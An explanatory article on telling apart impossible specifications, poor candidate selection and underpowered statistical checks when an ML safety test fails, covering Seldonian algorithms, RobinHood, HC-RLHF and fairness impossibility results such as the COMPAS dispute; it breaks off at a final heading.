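# Telling impossible specifications from underpowered checks when a safety test fails

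## Four reasons a safety check can fail

In machine learning, a safety check is a test on data that determines whether a model may be used. The developer starts with a specification, the full set of requirements that the system must meet, each with its own threshold. One requirement might be that no more than 5% of a chatbot's answers do harm. The developer then chooses one model, the candidate, and tests it on examples that were not used to choose it. The candidate passes only if the results show, at a stated confidence such as 95%, that it meets the specification, so it fails if the results are inconclusive.

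That rule keeps out models that merely looked safe on a small sample, but it makes failures hard to interpret. Perhaps no system could satisfy the requirements, or none that the developer is able to build. The developer may also have had a good model available and picked a worse one, or picked a good model and tested it on too few examples to show that it meets the requirements. The result usually looks the same in every case, but the fixes differ. For example, more test data can help a good model pass, but it won't help if no model can satisfy the requirements.

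### The check as an inequality

A candidate θ has a violation g(θ), the amount by which its true behaviour exceeds the threshold. Under a 5% limit on harmful answers, a model whose true rate is 7% has a violation of 2 percentage points, and one whose true rate is 4% has a violation of −1 point. The requirement holds when g(θ) ≤ 0, and the candidate's margin is its distance from the threshold.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presents a framework for training algorithms based on this inequality. The user chooses g to express the undesirable behaviour, and δ, the tolerable probability of error. The model that the algorithm returns must satisfy g(θ) ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the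 same form to language models. Its g is the average harmfulness of a model's responses, as scored by a second model trained on human judgements, minus a tolerance that the user sets.

No one can observe g(θ) directly, because it describes the model's behaviour over every prompt it might receive. A test estimates it from a sample, which may by chance make the model look safer than it is. The check therefore uses the data to compute an upper confidence bound, U, which lies above the true g(θ) with a stated probability, here 95%. The candidate passes only if U ≤ 0. A model that violates the requirement can pass only when U falls below the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a recent check of this sort. Its candidates are prompts for a language model that screens incoming requests, and a prompt qualifies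 only if the upper bound on its rate of missed attacks is no higher than a chosen limit.

With several requirements, the developer calculates the violation of each and takes the largest. If the largest is at or below zero, so are the rest. The same reasoning applies to the bounds. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a UMass Amherst tutorial on the 2019 framework, describes a test that computes one bound per requirement and returns the candidate only if none is above zero, which is equivalent to checking the largest bound. Adding requirements gives a good candidate more ways to fail, but it does not weaken the guarantee, because the largest bound is at least as high as the bound on whichever requirement the candidate violates most.

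### Splitting the bound into three parts

Call the chosen candidate θc, and let m be the smallest violation that any candidate available to the developer attains. Then:

U = m + [g(θc) − m] + [U − g(θc)]

The equation is true by arithmetic, since m and g(θc) cancel. It is useful because each part has its own cause. The number m is the best the developer could have done with a perfect search. The middle part is the chosen candidate's excess over that best. The last part is the allowance for sampling error, the gap between the bound and the truth. (Strictly, this gap also contains the luck of the particular sample, which averages out to nothing over many samples.)

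Learning theory has long used a similar split. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a trained network's shortfall into approximation error from the limits of the chosen class of networks, optimization error from the training algorithm, and statistical error from the finite sample. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, extended the older trade-off between approximation and estimation to cover imperfect optimization. The match with a safety check is close but not exact, because statistical error concerns the training data, whereas the allowance in U concerns the test data. A shortage of training data can leave the developer with a poor candidate, which shows up in the middle part.

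If m is above zero, no available candidate meets the specification, so the specification is impossible. Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024) define feasibility the same way in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, but with the signs reversed. They take each option's margin on the constraint it meets worst, then check whether the largest of these margins is positive or negative.

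An impossible specification can be contradictory, meaning that no system could meet all its requirements. Suppose that 5% of the messages on a platform are harmful, and the specification requires a filter to catch at least 90% of them while flagging no more than 2% of all messages. Catching 90% of the harmful messages means flagging at least 4.5% of all messages. Even a perfect detector must therefore miss at least one target, and the best compromise misses both by about 2.4 percentage points. A specification can also be unattainable, meaning that its requirements are consistent but none of the developer's candidates meets them. If the platform raised the flagging limit to 6%, a perfect detector would meet both requirements, but a developer whose best model catches only 70% of harmful messages would still fail. That developer might succeed later with a larger model or better inputs, but neither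 would resolve a contradiction.

When m is at or below zero, the specification is feasible because some available candidate meets it. If g(θc) is above zero, the chosen candidate does not meet it, and the developer has a search failure. UMass Amherst points out that a candidate chosen only for its score on the main objective, such as accuracy, will often fail the safety test. Such a failure is no evidence against the candidates that the developer passed over.

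In the remaining case, the candidate meets the specification but fails because the allowance lifts U above zero. Any check will occasionally fail such a candidate through bad luck. A check is underpowered if it has too little evidence to pass such a candidate with reasonable probability. Statisticians call the probability of passing it the check's power, and can calculate it before the test.

The table below uses invented violations, in percentage points, for four developers who all get the same result.

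| Cause of failure | Smallest violation any system could attain | Smallest violation among available candidates (m) | Chosen candidate's excess | Allowance for sampling error | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory specification | +6.8 | +6.8 | 0 | 0.9 | +7.7 |
| Unattainable specification | −3.0 | +6.8 | 0 | 0.9 | +7.7 |
| Search failure | −3.0 | −1.0 | 7.8 | 0.9 | +7.7 |
| Underpowered check | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 8.7 | +7.7 |

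The check reports only the last column. A developer who knows the size of the test can work out the usual allowance, and a large allowance is some reason to suspect an underpowered check. But it does not rule out the other causes, and U cannot be used to tell apart a contradictory specification, an unattainable one and a bad search. Some training algorithms make this ambiguity explicit by returning "No Solution Found" in place of a model. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an introduction to the 2019 framework, gives two reasons for that answer: the user has defined undesirable behaviour in a way that makes it impossible to avoid, or has asked for very high confidence and supplied little data.

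*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a real failure of this kind. In the study, a small language model answers on its own when its stated confidence clears a threshold, and a threshold is certified only if an upper bound on the error rate stays within a limit. Three pairings of a model and a question set passed with the limit at 20%, but none passed at 10%. The paper attributes this to a combination of the errors observed and the larger sample that a strict guarantee requires.

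The pairings probably did not all fail for the same reason. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-14B got only 8.1% of its answers wrong on the test questions, using the threshold that had passed at 20%. That is within the 10% limit, so too little evidence seems to be a large part of why the check failed. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same model got 14.2% of its answers wrong, even though it answered fewer than half the questions. More data might well not have helped there, but a stricter threshold might have.

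### A worked example: a 5% limit on harm

To put numbers on the allowance, a developer needs a formula for U. One of the simplest comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Take n independent observations, each between 0 and 1, such as prompts scored 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The probability that the observed average falls below the true average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the allowance:

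allowance = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The upper bound on the harm rate is the observed rate plus this allowance, and U is that bound minus the limit. Thomas and colleagues mention both Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t-test for computing the bound. The t-test usually gives a tighter bound but, unlike Hoeffding's inequality, it assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Both methods account only for sampling error, so the guarantee no longer holds if users send different prompts from those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues state this limitation for their own method.

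Suppose the limit is 5%, the confidence is 95% (so δ = 0.05), and the candidate gives harmful answers to 4% of the test prompts. With 200 prompts, the allowance is about 8.7 points, so the bound on the harm rate is 12.7% and the candidate fails. With 20,000 prompts, the allowance is about 0.87 points, so the bound is 4.87% and the candidate passes with the same observed rate. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times the data cuts it to a tenth. At an observed rate of 4%, the candidate needs roughly 15,000 prompts to pass.

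In the 200-prompt check, the allowance alone exceeds 5 points, so even a model that did no harm in the test would fail. A developer who saw one model after another fail might easily conclude that the 5% limit was unrealistic.

A safety check can fail partly because of the formula it uses. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any observations between 0 and 1, but this generality makes its bound loose when harms are rare. For yes-or-no outcomes, a developer can use the exact Clopper–Pearson bound instead. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses it to show that zero harms in 520 prompts puts the true rate below 0.57% at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's formula gives 5.4% for the same result, which would fail a 5% limit. A developer can therefore sometimes shrink the allowance without collecting new prompts. But the check may still fail with the better formula. With 8 harms in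 200 prompts, the exact bound is about 7.1%, still above the 5% limit.

Now suppose the best model in a different family has a true harm rate of 8%, so the smallest attainable violation is +3 points. When the observed rate matches the true one, Hoeffding's bound is 16.7% with 200 prompts, 8.87% with 20,000 and 8.09% with two million. The bound approaches 8% and stays above the limit. This family fails reliably at any test size, and larger tests make the failure more certain.

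### Two misdiagnoses

A developer who mistakes an underpowered check for an impossible specification will weaken a sound requirement. In the example, the 4% candidate fails on 200 prompts with a bound of 12.7%, and the developer raises the limit to 13% to let it through. The candidate was fine, but the new limit stays in place for later models. One that does harm 12% of the time, more than double the original limit, can then pass a 20,000-prompt test with a bound of 12.87%.

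Medicine has long made the same mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant benefit, but the pooled results of all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Most of the trials had been too small to detect an effect of that size, and because they didn't reach significance, doctors took a long time to recognise the treatment's value. The paper also cites a trial that enrolled 100 patients although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that mattered, yet the researchers concluded that the two treatments were equally effective.

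The opposite mistake is to keep gathering data for a requirement that no available candidate meets. The developer with the 8% family sees a failure, assumes the test was too small, and runs 20,000 prompts, then two million. Each round lowers the bound a little, which can look like progress. Researchers often make the same assumption that some option meets the requirement. Gangrade and colleagues studied constrained bandit problems, in which a learner tries actions one at a time while keeping risks within limits, and found that every existing method assumed some action satisfied the limits. They argue that finding no such action would show practitioners that their options are inadequate and push them to improve them. A developer who never checks whether any candidate can meet the requirement keeps running tests, and one who retests small samples until something passes may deploy a model that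 breaks the limit.

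## Training algorithms that can answer "no solution found"

Most training algorithms return a model no matter how poor their data are. A Seldonian algorithm first runs a safety check on its candidate model and returns No Solution Found (NSF) if the candidate fails. Thomas and colleagues named this class of algorithms after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, whose predictions are probabilistic.

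The guarantee applies to the algorithm, because any single model either meets a requirement or doesn't. If a developer collected fresh data many times and ran the algorithm on each set, at most a share δ of the runs would return a model that breaks the requirement. NSF counts as safe by definition, since the developer can usually keep the existing system. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how often the algorithm rejects good models, and an algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy it, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge.

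### From the data to an answer

Thomas and colleagues illustrate the steps with invented data about job applicants. Each record contains a score for the applicant's résumé, the applicant's actual aptitude, and which of two groups the applicant belongs to. The algorithm fits a line that predicts aptitude from the résumé score. To stop it from overrating one group and underrating the other, the specification limits the gap between the groups' average prediction errors to 0.1, with aptitude measured from −3 to 3. The algorithm works as follows:

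1. The user supplies g and δ. Here g is the size of the gap minus 0.1, and δ is 0.05. The user need not know the value of g for any particular line, only how to estimate it from data.
2. The algorithm splits the data, with 20% for choosing a candidate and 80% for checking it.
3. Candidate selection searches for the most accurate line that seems likely to pass the check. For each line, it estimates the gap from the 20% and adds an allowance based on the amount of data in the 80%. If the total is within 0.1, the line's score is its squared error. If not, its score is a penalty larger than any possible squared error, which grows with the excess. The line with the lowest score becomes the candidate.
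4. The safety check uses the 80% to compute U for that candidate.
5. If U is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns NSF.

Splitting the data keeps the bound valid because Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test both assume that the developer chose the candidate without the data used to test it. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian only if its guarantee holds, as it does with Hoeffding's inequality. They call a version that relies on the t-test quasi-Seldonian because its guarantee is only approximate.

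### Why selection uses a wider allowance

Candidate selection compares many models on the same data, so the winner is often a model that scored well by chance. Suppose a developer has 5,000 prompts, with 1,000 for selection and 4,000 for the check, and the limit on harmful answers is 5%. The developer compares a hundred models that each give harmful answers 6% of the time, so none is acceptable. If their sampling errors are independent, the lowest harm rate among them on the selection prompts will typically be about 4.1%. Adding the usual t-test allowance for 4,000 prompts gives a predicted bound of 4.6%, which suggests that the model with that rate will pass. On the check prompts, its harm rate is about 6%, so it fails.

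To reduce such failures, Thomas and colleagues double the t-test allowance during selection. The lucky model's predicted bound then rises to about 5.2%, so the algorithm will instead choose a model with a predicted bound below 5%, if there is one. The safety guarantee does not depend on the doubling, because it comes from the check on fresh data.

But the wider allowance can also lead selection to skip a good model. A model with a true harm rate of 4.2% would have a predicted bound of about 5.2%, although the check would typically give it a bound of 4.7% and pass it. Selection may then choose a safer model that is less useful. No single multiple suits every search, because the luckiest of a million models looks better than the luckiest of a hundred. Chittepu and colleagues chose theirs by experiment. During training, they use four times the t-test allowance for a batch of examples plus twice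 the allowance for the final check.

### Dividing the data

Every example used for selection is one fewer for the check, so a better search comes at the price of a larger allowance.

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *SNPL* by counting how often a method returned a new policy instead of the existing one. A policy here is a rule for choosing which treatment each person receives. In a simulation with 2,500 candidate policies, a method that split the data returned a new policy in 51% of runs when it used a quarter of the data for selection, 40% when it used half, and 21% when it used three quarters. The candidates and requirements were the same throughout, so the additional failures to return a new policy came from the split.

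Their own method, safe noisy policy learning (SNPL), uses the same data to shortlist policies and to check them, instead of splitting it. It adds random noise during selection so that no single observation can greatly change the shortlist. Because the shortlist then depends little on the details of the data, the check on the same data is still valid with somewhat wider bounds. Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on a consumer technology company's trial of text-message notifications. A new policy had to increase the number of users who stayed with the service without raising messaging costs by more than half.

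With 12,000 observations and 2,949 candidate policies, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, while the best alternative did so in only 34%. None of the policies SNPL returned broke the requirements. A developer using one of the alternatives would have failed to get a new policy about two-thirds of the time or more, even though good policies were available. But SNPL is not always the better choice. In the simulation with 2,500 policies, where the differences between policies were easier to detect, it returned a new policy in only 20% of runs.

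### One answer for several causes

NSF is ambiguous because the algorithm's last step compares U with zero and reports only the result. Thomas and colleagues describe two ways of getting NSF in the job-applicant example. In the first, a user might ask for both the gap in the groups' average predictions and the gap in their average prediction errors to be small. The difference between those gaps equals the difference in the groups' actual average aptitude, which no model can change. If the groups differ enough, the specification is contradictory, one of several conflicts between definitions of fairness, and any Seldonian algorithm should return NSF with high probability. The same algorithms also often return NSF for the original, feasible specification when they have little data.

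RobinHood, which Blossom Metevier and colleagues introduced in 2019, has the same ambiguity. It learns from records of past decisions, such as which applicants a bank lent to and whether they repaid. Metevier and colleagues say that either conflicting constraints or insufficient data can cause NSF, and RobinHood returns the same symbol for both.

A model returned on a single run is good evidence that the specification is feasible. If no available candidate met the specification, any model the algorithm returned would violate it, and the guarantee limits the probability of that to δ. NSF is good evidence that the specification is infeasible only if the algorithm would probably have returned a model had a good one existed.

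Suppose δ is 5% and a developer thinks a specification is equally likely to be feasible or infeasible. If the specification is infeasible, suppose the algorithm returns NSF 95% of the time, the lowest rate the guarantee allows. If the algorithm returns a model only 10% of the time when the specification is feasible, an NSF result raises the probability of infeasibility from 50% to 51%. If it returns a model 99% of the time when the specification is feasible, an NSF result raises that probability to about 99%. The output is NSF in both cases, so the developer cannot interpret it without estimating the check's power and how well the search works.

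The user's choice of g can also make NSF more likely. RobinHood lets users build g from simpler quantities, such as the approval rates for men and women. It computes a confidence interval for each quantity and combines the intervals. If men's approval rate is 60%, give or take 5 points, and women's is 55%, give or take 5 points, the observed gap is 5 points but the upper bound is 15. Ratios can be worse, because if the interval for the denominator includes zero, RobinHood cannot compute a finite bound and the candidate can't pass, however fair it is. More data may fix this by narrowing the interval.

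### What RobinHood's consistency theorem promises

Metevier and colleagues proved that NSF eventually becomes rare if a good enough solution exists. Their consistency theorem rests on five assumptions:

- Some policy meets the specification with a margin, so that its g is below zero by more than a small fixed amount.
- The violation g is a continuous function of the quantities that make it up.
- Estimates of each policy's reward converge to the true value as the data grow.
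- The confidence intervals also converge to the true values.
- The scores that guide selection vary smoothly from policy to policy, apart from jumps between regions.

Under these assumptions, the probability that RobinHood returns a policy approaches 1 as the amount of data goes to infinity.

The proof follows the algorithm's steps. As the selection data grow, the predicted bound for each policy approaches its true violation. Policies that violate the specification, or barely meet it, eventually score worse than the good policy that the theorem assumes exists, so the algorithm selects a candidate that meets the specification with some margin. The allowance in the check keeps shrinking, and once it is smaller than that margin, the candidate passes.

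The proof also assumes that selection finds the policy with the best score. In practice, RobinHood searches with CMA-ES, a general-purpose method that repeatedly samples trial solutions and concentrates on the better ones. CMA-ES may miss the best policy on a hard problem. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that this black-box search makes RobinHood hard to apply to large, high-dimensional data sets. NSF could therefore come from a search failure even with abundant data.

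The theorem's larger limitation is that it gives no sample size at which NSF would show that the specification is infeasible. If the probability of getting a policy does not approach 1 as the amount of data grows, at least one assumption must be false, and perhaps no good policy exists. But a developer has only a finite amount of data, so they cannot observe that limit.

No single sample size could do that for every problem, because smaller margins require more data. In the earlier example with Hoeffding's inequality, a candidate 1 percentage point below the limit needed about 15,000 prompts to pass. At a tenth of a point it would need about 1.5 million, and at a hundredth of a point about 150 million. However much data a developer has tried, some feasible specification with a smaller margin would probably still have produced NSF. A solution rate that stays flat as data grow is some evidence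 of infeasibility, but it can rule out only margins above a certain size.

### How often the algorithms return a model

The job-applicant experiment shows how much the result can depend on the statistical method. Thomas and colleagues ran each algorithm 200 times at each of several sample sizes. The version using the t-test began to return a line in most runs at about 10,000 applicants, while the version using Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000. At 100,000 applicants, the two versions would usually give opposite answers about the same specification. The Hoeffding version never returned a line that broke the limit, and the t-test version did so less than 5% of the time. Most of the Hoeffding version's extra NSFs were due to its more cautious bound.

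Thomas and colleagues also used real records from 43,303 students in Brazil. They predicted each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Ordinary linear regression, a neural network and a random forest tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two quasi-Seldonian versions kept the average prediction errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with approximately 95% probability.

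In a second experiment on the same students, the algorithms predicted whether a student's average grade would be above 3.0. Thomas and colleagues tried five definitions of fairness, one at a time, and averaged the results over 250 trials. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned models under every definition once they had a reasonable amount of data, with no significant loss of accuracy. They were the only algorithms tested that reliably enforced all five definitions. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two existing methods for training fair models, always returned a model, but each produced unfair behaviour under at least one definition.

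In the diabetes experiment, the researchers simulated a person with type 1 diabetes who takes insulin before meals. The algorithm searched for a better dosing rule, on the condition that low blood sugar did not become more common than under the initial rule. In 200 trials it never returned a rule that broke this condition, and it improved on the initial rule with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised it.

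The diabetes specification could not have been impossible, because the initial rule already met it exactly. When the algorithm kept that rule, it had only failed to show that a different one was safe. Developers can often make a specification feasible by comparing a new system with the current one instead of with a fixed limit. But this only requires the new system to be as safe as the current one, and a rule that merely matches the current system lacks the margin it needs to pass the check.

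Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on tutoring, loan approval and predictions of criminal reoffending. In the tutoring study, they invented an arithmetic operation, taught it to people through different tutorials, and then gave them a ten-question test. One version had 2,581 participants and included a deliberately biased tutorial, which gave men a clear definition and women a wrong one. They reweighted the data to represent a population that was 80% male. An algorithm that maximised only the average score might then select the biased tutorial, because most of the simulated students would benefit from it.

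In one loan experiment, the specification limited the difference between men's and women's approval rates to 23 percentage points. Across 50 trials with between 90 and 400 training examples, RobinHood was able to return fair policies. The loose limit partly explains why so little data was enough. The competing algorithms had no safety check, but they also soon returned fair policies because the most profitable policies happened to be fair. RobinHood's search was therefore easy, and the experiment is weak evidence of how often it would return "no solution found" when fairness and profit conflict.

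### A version for language models

Chittepu and colleagues brought the approach to language models in 2025 with High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (HC-RLHF). The method uses people's judgements of pairs of answers to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harmfulness. Candidate selection then trains the language model to produce answers with high reward scores while keeping a cautious upper estimate of its average cost below a limit. A t-test bound on held-out prompts determines whether the method returns the trained model or NSF.

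The researchers applied HC-RLHF to Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, but measured how often it returned an unsafe model only for the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B. They ran the method 30 times on data sets of 1,000 examples, with δ set at 10%. Every candidate passed the check, and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out set. If the runs were independent, zero failures in 30 puts the true failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows. However, the data sets were resampled from the same underlying data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

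None of these runs returned NSF, and the paper doesn't report how the solution rate changes with data size. A developer who got NSF from HC-RLHF would therefore have no published rates at other data sizes to help interpret it. In another experiment, on LLaMA3.2-3B, the researchers used 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the check, and tried five limits on the average cost score, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at every limit. Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no final check, failed at the two strictest limits. The researchers ran only one trial at each limit, so the experiment cannot show how often either method would succeed.

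The guarantee also covers only the cost model's average score. If the cost model scores a harmful answer as harmless, the check will count it as harmless too. Even with accurate scores, a low average can hide a small number of very harmful answers. For evidence beyond the cost model, Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare how LLaMA3.2-3B versions trained with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF answered 100 new prompts. GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF answer less harmful 46% of the time and the Safe RLHF answer 29%, with ties on the rest. That supports a relative improvement, but it doesn't show that either model's harm rate is below any particular limit.

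The limit has no fixed meaning either, because the cost model learns from comparisons and its training objective depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit people's judgements equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF adds terms to the objective that push harmful answers' scores up and harmless answers' scores down, but HC-RLHF leaves them out. A developer who gets NSF should therefore check how the cost scores correspond to actual harm before concluding that the limit is too strict or that there is too little data.

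### Related methods from 2026

Two methods from 2026 offer related guarantees. *Conformal Policy Control* points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns, but cannot regulate one that a third party has already trained. Its method gives a different type of guarantee, and the paper concludes that neither type is always better. High-probability bounds such as Seldonian ones are more conservative, but they protect against worst-case outcomes.

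*SMC-ES* (2026) searches for control policies and treats the minimum reward as adjustable. The user chooses a confidence level and a tolerable failure rate. The algorithm then looks for a policy and a minimum reward such that the policy breaks a safety constraint or falls short of that reward no more often than the user allows. When no policy performs well, the algorithm can lower the minimum reward, whereas a user who fixed it in advance might have set it too high for any policy to reach. The safety constraints aren't adjustable, so they can still be impossible to meet.

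## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met

The best-known contradictory specifications come from research on fairness. A developer might ask that a tool's risk labels be equally reliable for two groups, and that the tool make mistakes equally often about each group. If the predicted outcome is more common in one group, no tool that makes mistakes can meet both requirements exactly.

### The COMPAS dispute

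COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Some American courts use the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, checked which defendants the police arrested again within two years, and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

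The argument that followed turned on four terms:

- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk label.
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of people who did reoffend but had a low-risk label.
- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of people with a higher-risk label who did reoffend.
- A score has **calibration** if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to.

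| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, as the PPVs show. Other critics noted that the scores were calibrated. ProPublica replied that things look very different to the defendants whom the tool wrongly classifies as future criminals.

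Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed on the same data that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and that its PPVs were roughly equal at any cutoff of 4 or higher. She also showed how the error rates affect defendants. Suppose a court gives the maximum sentence to everyone labelled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is then the difference in FPR multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If the maximum is 12 months longer than the minimum, the rates in the table imply that black defendants who will not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average.

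### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova proved that the unequal error rates were a consequence of the roughly equal PPVs. The proof needs only the four counts in the table. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them are positives, meaning people for whom the predicted outcome is true. The system correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives pN(1 − FNR) true positives. Among the people it flags, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N negatives gives the FPR:

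FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of the outcome, which the developer does not control. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the other factors are equal, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR.

Suppose a system has a positive predictive value of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, it finds 350 of the 500 positives. For 70% of its flags to be correct, it must flag 500 people, including 150 of the 500 negatives, so the false positive rate is 30%. In the second group, it finds 210 of the 300 positives and must flag 300 people, including 90 of the 700 negatives, so the false positive rate is 12.9%.

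More data cannot close this gap. The 95% confidence interval would be about 17 points, plus or minus 5, with 1,000 people in each group, and 17 points, plus or minus half a point, with 100,000 in each.

In the COMPAS data, the difference in base rates alone would have produced a large gap in FPR. If the tool had had the same PPV and FNR for black defendants as for white ones, its FPR would have been 38% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that to remove the gap while keeping the PPVs equal, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend, when it actually missed 28%.

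A developer can choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova suggests that it may often be best to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. If COMPAS's overall FPR of 32% and FNR of 37% had applied to both groups, the PPV would have been about 67% for black defendants and 56% for white ones. A higher-risk label would then mean different things for black and white defendants, which Northpointe's criterion is meant to prevent.

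### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% are positives, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** negatives have the same average score in both groups.
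- **Balance for the positive class:** positives have the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" considers three fairness criteria. The score must be calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted outcome must receive the same average score in every group, and so must people who do not have it. The paper proves that a score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

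The main idea of the proof takes a few lines. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of the negatives and y that of the positives. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. The equation becomes x = 1 − y for a group with a base rate of 50% and x = 0.43(1 − y) for a group with a base rate of 30%. Both can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and many values of x and y satisfy them.

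The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it applies to human judgement as well as to algorithms. It assumes that the scorer already knows the true probability of the outcome for every combination of recorded facts, so even unlimited training data would not help.

The criteria conflict when base rates differ and the available facts leave some uncertainty about the outcome, as they surely do for reoffending. Because of the second exception, logic alone does not make the criteria contradictory. How much uncertainty must remain depends on how accurately the available data can predict the outcome.

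### Useless systems that pass

Under the exception for equal base rates, a system can satisfy all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions and still have no practical value. If 40% of each group are positives, giving everyone a score of 0.4 meets the conditions but doesn't help a judge distinguish one person from another.

Some criteria are as easy to satisfy when base rates differ between groups as when they are equal. A system that flags nobody has a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100% in every group, so its error rates match. If it flags people by coin toss, both rates are 50% in every group. A score equal to each person's group base rate is calibrated, though it ignores everything else about them.

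These systems would therefore pass a specification that limits only the differences between groups. The developer also needs a performance requirement, such as finding at least 70% of the positives. But adding this requirement may make a feasible specification impossible, so passing the fairness criteria alone doesn't show that the full specification is feasible.

### What a tolerance changes

Both theorems concern exact equality, which few specifications require. Suppose the specification allows the PPVs, FNRs and FPRs to differ by up to 5 percentage points each. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, equal PPVs of 70% and equal FNRs of 30% put the FPRs 17 points apart. The developer can narrow this gap by letting the PPV and FNR each be 5 points higher in the first group than in the second, with averages still at 70% and 30%. The gap in FPR then falls to about 11 points, which is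 still more than the 5 points allowed.

Better prediction would solve the problem. At a PPV of 90% and an FNR of 30% in both groups, the FPRs are 7.8% and 3.3%, and the 4.4-point gap is within the tolerance. If the developer also uses the tolerances in the other criteria, an average PPV of about 81% is enough. So a developer whose best model has a PPV of 70% can't meet the specification, but the specification isn't contradictory.

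This depends on measuring the tolerance in percentage points. When the PPVs and FNRs are equal, the *ratio* of the two FPRs equals the ratio of the groups' odds, which here is 2.3. A better model reduces both FPRs but leaves that ratio unchanged. Even at a PPV of 90%, innocent people in the first group are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second. The same model can therefore meet a 5-point limit on the difference and fail a limit of 1.2 on the ratio.

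Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If each condition holds to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or positives in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where:

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

At ε = 1%, f is about 0.105, so groups with base rates 20 points apart would need an average score of nearly 0.9 among positives, which requires very accurate prediction. At ε = 5%, f is about 0.32. A 20-point gap is smaller than this, so the theorem alone does not rule out any level of accuracy. The theorem therefore supports the claim that approximate fairness needs similar base rates or good prediction, but at the tolerances people actually use, it barely constrains how similar the base rates or how good the predictions must be.

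### How many systems remain

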